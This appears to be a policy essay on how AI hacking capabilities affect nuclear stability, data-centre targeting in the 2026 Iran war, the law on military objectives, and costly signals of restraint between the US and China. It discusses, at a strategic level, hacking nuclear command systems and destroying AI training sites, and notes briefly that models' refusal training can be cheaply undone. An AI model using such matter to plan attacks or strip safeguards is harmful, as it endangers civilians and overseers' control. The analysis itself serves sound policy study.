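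A hypothetical crisis shows how this could lead to war. States A and B both claim an island worth 150 to A. A would lose 1,000 in a war in which B's missiles landed. For simplicity, the example ignores all other losses from fighting.

1. Months before the crisis, A's hackers get into B's command system and plant code that A believes has a 90 per cent chance of preventing a launch. A tells nobody.
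2. B lands troops on the island and hints that it would use nuclear weapons to keep them there. B reasons that A would lose 150 by giving way and 1,000 by fighting, so it expects A to give way.
3. A puts its expected loss from a war at 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This is less than the island is worth, so A refuses to back down.
4. B takes the refusal for a bluff, because by B's figures A would be mad to fight. It raises the alert level of its nuclear forces to frighten A.
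5. A now fears an attack. It also knows that B could close the access at any time, perhaps through a routine software update, so it has a reason to strike B's missiles at once.

Without access, A would have given up the island. If B had known about the access and could not have closed it in time, it would have had good reason to withdraw. War becomes likely because the two sides act on different estimates of what would happen.

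Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if B suspects an intrusion. B's security staff may find a real intrusion or raise a false alarm, and they may or may not be able to repair any damage.

| What B believes | A has access | A has no access |
|---|---|---|
| Its system is sound | High risk of war | Deterrence works |
| There is an intrusion it cannot fix | A can press B for concessions, or B may fire before it loses its weapons | A can gain concessions by bluffing, or B may fire before it loses its weapons |
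| It has found and fixed an intrusion | B trusts A less, and the crisis may worsen | B trusts A less, and the crisis may worsen |

Most earlier writers worried that a frightened state would fire its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen but point out that a state can also decide to compromise when it learns that the balance of power is worse for it than it thought.

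They expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to break into the other's networks, and the weak state is less likely to notice. A small arsenal also makes an attack more tempting, since disabling a few missiles could save whole cities. The United States and China are also a dangerous pair. The danger is lower between two states with large arsenals and good network defences, such as the United States and Russia.

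The evidence that states would try to interfere with an adversary's nuclear command systems comes partly from the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to send false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that hacking nuclear command systems adds only slightly to a very small risk, but they think even a slight increase matters when the possible result is nuclear war.

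### How players treated an exploit and a weakness

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes war games that tested part of this argument, with 115 teams each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state. Schneider and colleagues gave each team an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own system, both or neither. They said the exploit had "a high probability of success" and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and they described the weakness in nearly the same words.

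After the milder crisis, teams faced a severe one in which the neighbour had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first. The results differed mainly between teams that had the exploit and teams that did not.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used the exploit in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
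|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Many players regarded the exploit as less escalatory because it was covert, but their plans often combined it with something more violent. In the severe crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned attacks without it. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

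Knowing about their own weakness mostly made players more careful. On teams with only the weakness, about 60 per cent of players said it had led to nuclear restraint in the milder crisis, and 48 per cent said so in the severe one. No team cited fear of the weakness in its written plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. But some teams responded by automating retaliation or delegating authority. One told local commanders to launch if the neighbour attacked with nuclear weapons or successfully hacked the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. Under such an order, a cyberattack, or a software fault mistaken for one, could start a nuclear war.

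The games support the first half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, that a secret advantage makes its owner bolder. They could not test the second half, that a rival unaware of its weakness will stand firm, because no opposing team was in that position. The figures for nuclear use also rest on few cases, since 21 per cent of one group is roughly six teams if the teams were divided about evenly. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case. They think such a powerful exploit is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups.

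### What a public AI demonstration adds

A demonstration like Mythos Preview's provides almost no evidence that anyone has access to a nuclear command system. The models that took over Britain's hardest test network started with a connection to it, which someone attacking an isolated military network would lack. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes how hard such a connection is to get. An attacker targeting the command posts would have to tap fibre-optic cables, often on the enemy's own soil, or intercept encrypted radio and satellite links. To sabotage the weapons themselves, the attacker would have to tamper with components such as semiconductors before they were installed, which takes years of planning.

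The isolation of nuclear command systems is a matter of degree, however. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 such systems, and many other military networks feed or could feed into them. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the Precipice* (2026) warns that replacing analogue equipment with digital systems brings new cyber vulnerabilities as well as greater speed and resilience. A general who learns that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, may reasonably wonder what flaws remain in military software that far fewer people have examined.

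How far this doubt should go depends on whether a rival has a route into the system. Suppose the general sees a 5 per cent chance that a rival has one, and a 40 per cent chance that a rival with a route could find a usable flaw. The chance that the rival could disable the system is then 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 per cent. If the demonstration raises the second figure to 90 per cent, that chance more than doubles, to 4.5 per cent. It cannot exceed 5 per cent however good the model becomes at finding flaws, unless the model also helps the rival to get in.

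This doubt could make a crisis safer. Gartzke and Lindsay's worst case depends on a state being sure of a deterrent that no longer works, and a demonstration makes it harder to stay sure. In the war games, players who knew of a weakness tended to hold back. A state with such doubts could also use AI to look for flaws in its own command system. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, although it generally gives AI in nuclear operations a low priority.

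The effect on the side with the better models is more worrying. Many teams invented an exploit they did not have, so a president who had read about Mythos might well assume that American hackers could switch off an enemy's missiles. Advisers would have to explain that taking over a simulated company is a different task from disabling missiles. An exaggerated idea of what the published tests mean is enough to cause this overconfidence, even without a secret operation.

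Public demonstrations also make bluffing easier. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* observes that attacks on nuclear command give states incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A government whose companies have published impressive test results could falsely hint that it has access to a rival's nuclear command systems, and the rival would find the hint harder to dismiss. The rival might make concessions or delegate authority to its commanders.

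Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind, because they are more feasible than disabling a command post. If an attacker alters a little of the information reaching a warning centre, the staff may stop believing any of it. A demonstration might weaken that trust slightly without any attack, since operators who have heard about AI hackers may blame them for an ordinary fault. In a crisis, they could ignore a true warning, the opposite of the mistake Petrov avoided. There is no direct evidence yet that the 2026 demonstrations have affected nuclear operators in this way.

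The National Security Agency's reported search for weak points in Chinese infrastructure could also reduce China's confidence in its nuclear forces, because modern states often use the same sensors and data centres for conventional and nuclear warning. If China found American code in a shared centre, it might be unable to tell whether the target was its conventional forces or its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

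### Which states have most reason to react

Horowitz argues that a state's response to AI depends on how confident it already is in its second strike. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may accept the risks of automated warning or launch, which a confident state has little reason to take. By this reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers may likewise reflect its conventional inferiority to the United States, which makes it rely more on its nuclear forces.

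Horowitz adds that authoritarian leaders may distrust their own officers and prefer a machine that will carry out orders. They may also see automation as a way to make their threats believable, since a rival cannot hope that someone will lose their nerve if the response is automatic. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines the possibility that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

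Horowitz was writing about AI within nuclear forces, so applying the argument to a rival's cyber demonstration is an inference. If the argument does apply, the same announcement would cause much more alarm in Pyongyang than in Washington. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea already threatens a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it judges that a "fatal military attack" on important strategic targets is coming. Little is known about how its leaders interpreted the 2026 announcements.

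### The case that the danger is overstated

Blinding a command system for a few hours leaves the missiles intact. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the victim would eventually recover and expect another attack, so cutting communications makes sense only together with a strike on the weapons. That strike would be very difficult against a large arsenal. Horowitz points out that mobile launchers may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and that tracking submarines across an ocean would require advances in batteries and sensors as well as AI. If a state has varied weapons and several ways of sending orders, an attacker also needs a separate exploit for each. Schneider concludes that cyber operations will probably not have the "Armageddon effects" that many people fear.

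Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons and to distrust systems they cannot test thoroughly. Scharre and Depp note that China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The agreement covers only part of the problem, because it still allows a state to give local officers the authority to launch.

Experiments give some further reassurance. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. But the games concerned AI across a rival's whole national security system and took place three years before Mythos Preview, so they are weaker evidence about players who have just learned that a model can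 take over a defended network. In a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider also said that no cyberattack had yet produced nuclear effects. This is encouraging, although nuclear crises are rare and most of the record predates capable AI hackers.

The reassuring arguments are strongest for states with large, varied arsenals and time to adapt. According to a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, threats to the second strike face underappreciated constraints, but fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before states adjust. Nuclear command systems change slowly. The United States began a modernisation programme in 2017, and Schneider and colleagues put its cost at more than $77 billion. By contrast, AI models went from failing all of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks to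 passing most of them in about a year. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such a review could find some weaknesses before a crisis, but replacing the equipment might still take years.

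## Why data centres have become military targets

States have already attacked data centres, the buildings full of networked computers that AI depends on, whereas the evidence on attacks against nuclear command systems comes mostly from war games. In the 2026 war between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other, both sides bombed data centres. Most of the known damage fell on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other organisations. A government considering force against a rival's AI programme could learn something from Amazon's losses, though its task would be much harder than Iran's.

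### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The next day Iran flew Shahed 136 drones, which explode on impact, into two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, puts the attack before sunrise. But an Amazon status message quoted by 404 Media put the first impact at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4.30 p.m. in the UAE. The commentary may have mistaken Pacific time for local time.

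A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, failed soon afterwards. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an independent log of Amazon's status messages, records the first fault there on the morning of 2 March. Amazon blamed a drone strike close to the building. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data centre or at something else nearby.

Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Banks and payment companies in the UAE had trouble running their services. Inverarity (2026) reports in *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* that Careem, the region's largest taxi and delivery platform, needed 48 hours to restore its service fully.

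Amazon groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, so that the other zones can keep working if a fire or power cut closes one. It had not planned for a war, and drones badly impaired two of the UAE's three zones at once.

This kind of backup works much better against accidents than against an enemy. Suppose, using invented figures, that accidents have a 1 per cent chance of destroying any given zone in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three zones is 0.01³, or one in a million. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the enemy has an even chance of destroying each zone. The chance of losing all three to war that year is 0.05 × 0.5³, or one in 160.

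On 2 March, Amazon expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day. On 1 April, another Iranian strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecommunications company that manages AWS systems in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had started a fire at the premises of a company it did not name. A second zone failed that month, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. By 30 April, Amazon was warning that repairs in the Gulf would take months, according to Tom's Hardware.

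On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which had claimed the March strikes, said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. Two weeks later, Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) treated the attack as real and cited satellite images of extensive damage, though earlier strikes could have caused some of it.

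*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Amazon did not say how much data was lost. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, but others had waited too long to do so. In early September, MongoDB, which runs its database service on AWS, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that they could not run, move or back up their databases in Bahrain.

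### Military use of the cloud, and Claude's part in it

Iran's main public justification for the March strikes was that Amazon helps its enemies fight. State television claimed the strikes were meant to identify the role these centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. About ten days later, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that Iran regarded as targets, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the American software company Palantir.

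Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and hosts Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps American forces choose targets. Buzatu writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped identify and rank around 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). In the same article, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. Despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said Claude could stay in military systems for up to six months. Iranian state media made use of these reports and, according to Tech Policy Press, called Amazon's sites legitimate targets because the American military was using AI hosted on AWS, such as Claude, to analyse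 intelligence and simulate war.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. The reports about Claude do not establish this, because AWS has data centres in many countries. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises unless an official authorises an exception, and Just Security knew of no such exception for the Gulf. Just Security thought the military was more likely to run AI models there than to store data, since a nearby computer responds faster, but found no public evidence of either.

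RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings it hit. Iran may have believed that AWS as a whole was part of the American war effort, but it probably had little confidence that these strikes would weaken that effort.

### Retaliation, economic pressure and symbolism

Iran presented the July attack as retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was under construction. The March strikes were part of its response to the wider American and Israeli campaign. They came before the attacks on Iranian data centres, so they were not retaliation for them. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. In an August article, Goldman counts only one American attack on an Iranian data centre. The number is therefore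 uncertain, but in both accounts Iran attacked data centres first.

Economic pressure explains the choice of targets better than the data centres' military use does. Iran was also attacking its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. The Gulf states had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, partly to reduce their dependence on oil, and drone attacks on data centres damage the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. RUSI adds that such attacks use up scarce air defence missiles. Iran could achieve all of this without knowing who was using the servers.

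The pressure seems to have had some effect. By August insurers were charging much more to cover data centres in the region, and some would not cover certain risks. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions a September report that the UAE was revising its plans for AI data centres. The country was considering putting some of them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

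But pressure on the Gulf states did not keep the United States out of the war. In July, four months after the first strikes on Amazon, American attacks resumed after a truce. In October, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, repeated the threat that further American attacks would put data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk.

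Amazon is also a famous American company. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that from Iran's point of view it "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI site being built in Abu Dhabi with backing from OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. An unfinished site can have contributed little to the war, so the threat fits an economic and symbolic motive better than a military one. *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, in the Cobb County Courier, likewise suggests that Iran may have wanted to attract attention and shock the world economy.

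### No known link to displays of cyber capability

None of these accounts connects Iran's choice of targets to a demonstration of what AI can do in cyberspace. The complaint about Claude comes closest, but it concerned intelligence analysis and war simulation, not hacking.

The dates also rule out the most prominent demonstration, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, as a cause of the early attacks. Iran first hit Amazon's sites 37 days before the announcement, and the strike of 1 April came six days before it. Anthropic had already published a report on hackers who used Claude, but the hackers were Chinese, so the report gave Iran no obvious reason to bomb Amazon.

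The July attack is a better test because by then Iran could have cited the June report that the NSA could use Mythos against Iranian networks. Instead, it justified the attack by citing Darkhovin and Amazon's services to American military intelligence. Iran might have meant the NSA when it mentioned intelligence, but nothing in the reported statements shows this.

A demonstration could still matter indirectly in a later war. A government that sees a company's models as part of a rival's arsenal, as Chinese military researchers saw DeepMind's, may more readily see the company's buildings the same way. The Gulf attacks fit that reasoning in that Iran treated a private company as part of the American war effort, but it did so because of the company's military contracts.

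### The legal test for a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, restricts attacks to military objectives. A building qualifies only if it meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action".
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would, in the circumstances at the time, bring a "definite military advantage".

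"Use" means what the building does now, and "purpose" means what its owners or users intend it to do later. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but this definition still binds them because all states accept it as customary law.

To meet the first condition, the building itself must be serving the armed forces or be going to serve them, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. The advantage from attacking it must also be concrete rather than speculative. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

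Commercial data centres are hard to classify because many customers share them. In a building with 1,000 servers, a bank might use 600, a group of hospitals 350, and an air force the other 50 to choose targets. Those 50 servers contribute to military action, and destroying them would slow the air force down, so the building meets both conditions for a military objective. If the air force has backups elsewhere, the attacker gains less, but Just Security argues that the gain still counts as definite.

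Under the dominant view, military use of 50 of a data centre's 1,000 servers makes the whole building a military objective. The attacker must then apply the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that when a building cannot be divided, damage to its civilian parts does not count as civilian harm, so they would leave out the other 950 servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include them. On either view, the attacker must count hospital patients who would foreseeably die because their doctors lost access to records, but not bank customers who merely could not log in.

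The attacker must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, this could mean disabling the 50 servers with a cyber operation instead of bombing the building. A state with very good AI hackers would therefore find it harder to argue that it had to bomb.

Lawyers disagree about how certain it is that the Gulf strikes were unlawful. Moffet and Travers think they were probably war crimes, because no public evidence shows that the buildings served a military purpose, and even if they did, a drone cannot hit only the military servers inside. Just Security says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or future military use, but that too little information is public to settle the matter. Iran's own account weakens its case, because an attacker has to establish a building's military role before striking, and Iranian television presented the attack as a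 way to discover that role.

Retaliation is also a poor legal excuse. Article 52, reproduced in *Additional Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949) (Extracts)* (2022), forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Iran never became a party to the treaty, so the ban binds it only to the extent that customary law contains the same rule.

### When an AI laboratory's data centre would qualify

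The Intercept (2026) asked whether the law would allow an attack on an Amazon data centre in Indiana, an $11 billion site whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, replied that the site could be a lawful target if it were still training a model for military operations, for instance by improving the model's ability to classify objects, but that past use is not enough.

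Publishing impressive test results does not make a laboratory's data centre a military objective, because the results are evidence of what a model can do, not of who uses the building. If an intelligence agency ran the same model there to support operations in a war, the data centre would probably become one. An enemy would have trouble knowing this, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs, and they can move that work between buildings.

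Article 52(2) also governs only how states fight once an armed conflict has begun. A state that bombed a laboratory in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all under the United Nations Charter, which forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A rival's rapid progress in AI is not an armed attack, so a preventive strike on a training site would be very hard to justify.

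### Reaching and destroying a frontier site

To stop a programme that is developing the most capable AI models, an attacker would usually have to hit sites in the programme's home country. Iran could reach the UAE and Bahrain with cheap drones because both countries are just across the Gulf. To hit a site in Indiana, which is far beyond the range of Iran's Shahed drones, an attacker would need long-range missiles, bombers, submarines near the coast, or agents who could launch small drones from inside the country.

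Air defences did not stop the strikes on the Gulf sites, although the United States had air defence systems and radars in Bahrain. Iran claimed to have attacked those in July as well. A missile or bomber heading for the middle of the United States or China would have to travel much further, giving the defender more time to detect and stop it. Drones launched by agents near the site would avoid most of those defences. The Gulf strikes provide little evidence about either kind of attack.

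Iran's attacks are evidence of how easily a data centre breaks once something reaches it. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA described data centres to Goldman as essentially giant warehouses with very expensive equipment inside, and owners can do little to harden them against bombs. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the largest are the size of small cities, so they are difficult to hide and extremely expensive to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja made much the same claim when they defended MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, and Iran's attacks support that part of their argument.

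### Spare capacity and copies of the model

Destroying a data centre delays an AI programme only if the laboratory cannot do the work elsewhere. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because an ordinary banking application needs only a small share of a cloud company's machines. *Cloud to ground*, published in an Australian policy institute's *The Strategist*, compares this flexibility to that of a military network designed to survive attack. A large training run is much harder to move because it may need hundreds of thousands of fast chips close together, and such chips are scarce even in peacetime.

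Suppose an attacker destroys two of a laboratory's five equal sites when six months of training remain. If the other three can share the work perfectly, the remaining training takes 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 months, a delay of four months. The laboratory could shorten the delay by renting more chips or diverting some from its customers. But if the run depends on one huge site and the attacker destroys it, training stops until the laboratory finds or builds another. A country that concentrates its training in a few places is therefore more exposed than Amazon was.

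Finished models are much easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Amazon's customers lost data permanently only when they had no copy outside the damaged sites, and a laboratory with a valuable model would probably keep one elsewhere. An attacker would have to find and destroy every copy, and the researchers would still know how they had built the model.

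### War with a nuclear power

UNIDIR calls the March 2026 attack the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Before then, a government might have assumed they were off limits. Iran has now attacked them more than once and the United States has done the same, so other states at war may well follow. UNIDIR also warns that a state trying to cut off an enemy's cloud services might attack data centres in neutral countries, because military computing can be done far from the fighting.

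None of the states whose data centres came under attack had nuclear weapons. The United States was also already attacking Iran when Iran struck Amazon, so Iran had less to lose by provoking Washington further. China, by contrast, would be starting a war with a nuclear power if it bombed an American laboratory in peacetime, and American warning crews might mistake a conventional missile on its way to Indiana for a nuclear one. The United States would face the same danger if it bombed a laboratory in China. Iran's willingness to hit a commercial site in Bahrain during a war is very weak evidence that China or the United States would take that risk to delay a rival's next model by a few months.

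## Whether reassurance and negotiation can lower the perceived threat

China would have less reason to risk a war over an American laboratory if it believed the United States would not use the laboratory's models against it. The foreign analyst who put the threat to her country at 0.51 would lower that figure if she became less sure that American intentions were hostile, even though the model was just as capable.

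In February 2026, Patell and Guest examined how the United States might make rivals feel less threatened. They focused on a larger danger than hacking, a "decisive strategic advantage", which is an AI lead so great that its owner could get its way in every field indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that expects one may fear for its survival and go to war first. They propose that the United States show restraint by giving other countries reason to believe it would not threaten their survival even if it could. They argue that this would serve American interests because a war with a near-equal would do great harm even to the likely winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

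### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise of restraint alone is weak evidence of a government's intentions, because an aggressive government would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore consider four ways a government could back the promise by accepting some disadvantage.

| Signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The United States publicly pledges to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose its reputation by breaking the pledge |
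| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | It spends researchers' time on making models follow a published rule to respect sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It takes on the continuing cost of that research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | It puts AI chips in a country it does not control, which can seize or destroy them if it breaks the promise |

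Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint in their model because an aggressive government is more willing to pay them than a restrained one. In an example with invented numbers, a war would cost the United States 20, and dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 20 for a signal that avoids the war, while the aggressive one would pay up to 120 because it also expects to gain 100 from domination. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing either of them pay. Research on how AI models behave is an even weaker signal, because AI developers have their own reasons to do it.

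Tying hands can work because the sender faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is greater than 100, even an aggressive government keeps the promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. Chips held abroad work the same way, except that the penalty is a material loss instead of a damaged reputation. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. However, the two sides would have to agree on how many chips were enough, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. An enemy of the host country might also bomb them, as Iran's strikes on Amazon suggest.

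### Growing gains and changing intentions

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect all these signals. The "power shift" problem is that the penalty for breaking a pledge may look large now but small once AI has made the state that gave it much stronger. A pledge backed by a penalty of 100 fails if the gain from breaking it rises to 300. The penalty itself may also shrink. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and a dominant state would have less reason to care what other governments thought. This is a version of the commitment problem that can lead to preventive war.

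The "type shift" problem is that intentions may change. A new president may take office, or the same officials may want more once they have the power to take it. Patell and Guest show that a rival reassured about today's government will still refrain from attacking only if

p ≤ c ÷ V,

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if it were dominated. With c at 20 and V at 100, it holds back only while p is at most 20 per cent. Regular diplomacy helps a little here, because the rival has more chances to notice a change of attitude.

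A "foreclosure guarantee" would address both problems by removing the option to attack. The United States could build models that were unable to carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that refused even when their operator ordered it. The option would remain unavailable even if the United States stood to gain more from an attack or had a new president.

No one knows how to give such a guarantee yet. Developers cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training for little money. The rival would have to verify that the models it knows about are limited as promised and that no others exist, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A limited model might also help to build a successor without the limit. Even if developers solved all this, limiting models would seriously weaken cyber defense, because a model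 without the skills to attack software would also be worse at patching it.

### What a demonstration does to a rival's uncertainty

Reassurance becomes easier if the rival has doubts to begin with. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it. Its estimate of the danger is roughly

chance of domination = chance that the advantage is possible × chance that the United States gets it × chance that it uses it.

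If the rival puts each of the three probabilities at 50 per cent, their product is 12.5 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent at which it would attack, so it waits even without reassurance. With the other two probabilities still at 50 per cent, it would wait until it thought the United States was 80 per cent likely to attempt domination once it had the means.

If a demonstration raises the first two figures to 70 per cent each, the danger becomes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 24.5 per cent, and the rival has a reason to attack. To prevent this, the United States has to bring the third figure below about 41 per cent. A country that gives an impressive demonstration must therefore provide more reassurance.

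The April announcement of Mythos Preview probably had a much smaller effect than this, since breaking into browsers is far less than dominating a country. A demonstration can also lower a rival's estimate of the threat. A government that imagines the worst may be relieved to learn that a leading model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, or that it took over a simulated network only when nobody was defending it. Such evidence reassures a rival only about the model tested, because the other side may secretly have a stronger one.

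Reassurance can reveal capabilities that adversaries did not know about. Patell and Guest discuss having the Pentagon declare that it would use AI-derived weapons from its most secret programmes only in response to aggression, but they warn that adversaries could infer from this that such weapons were on the way. Similarly, a government that promised restraint with an undisclosed hacking model would reveal that the model existed, as a public demonstration would.

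### Sharing flaws with a rival's defenders

Hacking seldom threatens a country's survival, so a modest penalty may outweigh the gain from breaking a promise. But a victim may never notice that the promise was broken, so verification is the main problem for each of the measures that follow. These measures apply Patell and Guest's reasoning to matters they did not examine.

An American agency or company could report flaws to the Chinese organisations whose software contains them. The most useful reports would concern software that only Chinese organisations use, which Project Glasswing does little to protect. Reporting these flaws could close off a possible NSA route into Chinese systems but would not harm American users. Early sharing is riskier for software that both countries use, because Chinese state hackers could learn of a flaw through the reporting law and exploit it until Americans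 had installed the patch.

The recipient can easily confirm that a reported flaw is real, but not that the sender has reported everything. It could roughly judge how much was withheld by searching the same software itself. If Chinese defenders find 50 flaws and 45 of them are already on the American list, the Americans have probably withheld few flaws of that difficulty. If only 10 are on the list, the Americans either missed the rest or withheld them. The comparison cannot cover flaws that Chinese tools are too weak to find, which are the ones the NSA would most want to keep secret.

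Sharing flaws is also a sunk cost, but a small one for a country whose models can soon find others. Patell and Guest's model predicts that an aggressive government would be willing to share them too. The reports would even show China that Americans had been searching Chinese software for flaws. The benefit to China is more practical than reassurance, since a patched flaw can no longer be exploited, whatever the sender intended.

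### Widening access to defensive tools

Anthropic or OpenAI could also respond to Beijing's reported complaint in August about lack of access by admitting selected Chinese banks, hospitals and software makers to its programmes for defenders. These organisations could then search their own code for flaws with the models that worry Beijing.

The company would have trouble checking how recipients used their access to the model. A Chinese agency could submit an American router's code through a friendly firm and ask for its flaws. The company could catch some of this by comparing submissions with known software, but it would miss stolen code it had never seen. Competitors could also use their access for distillation, training their own models on the outputs.

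A narrower service would accept code and return only repairs. This would make copying harder, although a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its repair. Chinese organisations would also have to hand their source code to an American company, and those who had read that Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA would probably refuse. Running the model on isolated machines in a third country, with observers from both sides, might reassure them, but it would also expose the model's weights to theft.

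Access to American models becomes less useful to Chinese defenders as Chinese models improve. They can already run Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on their own machines, as can defenders and attackers elsewhere. An American offer of access would be most useful in the months before a Chinese laboratory matched the model, but an American company would also be most reluctant to make the offer then.

### A pledge to leave nuclear command alone

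The two governments could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. The November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control does not cover hacking. Such a pledge would constrain them because a government caught breaking it would damage its reputation and might face retaliation.

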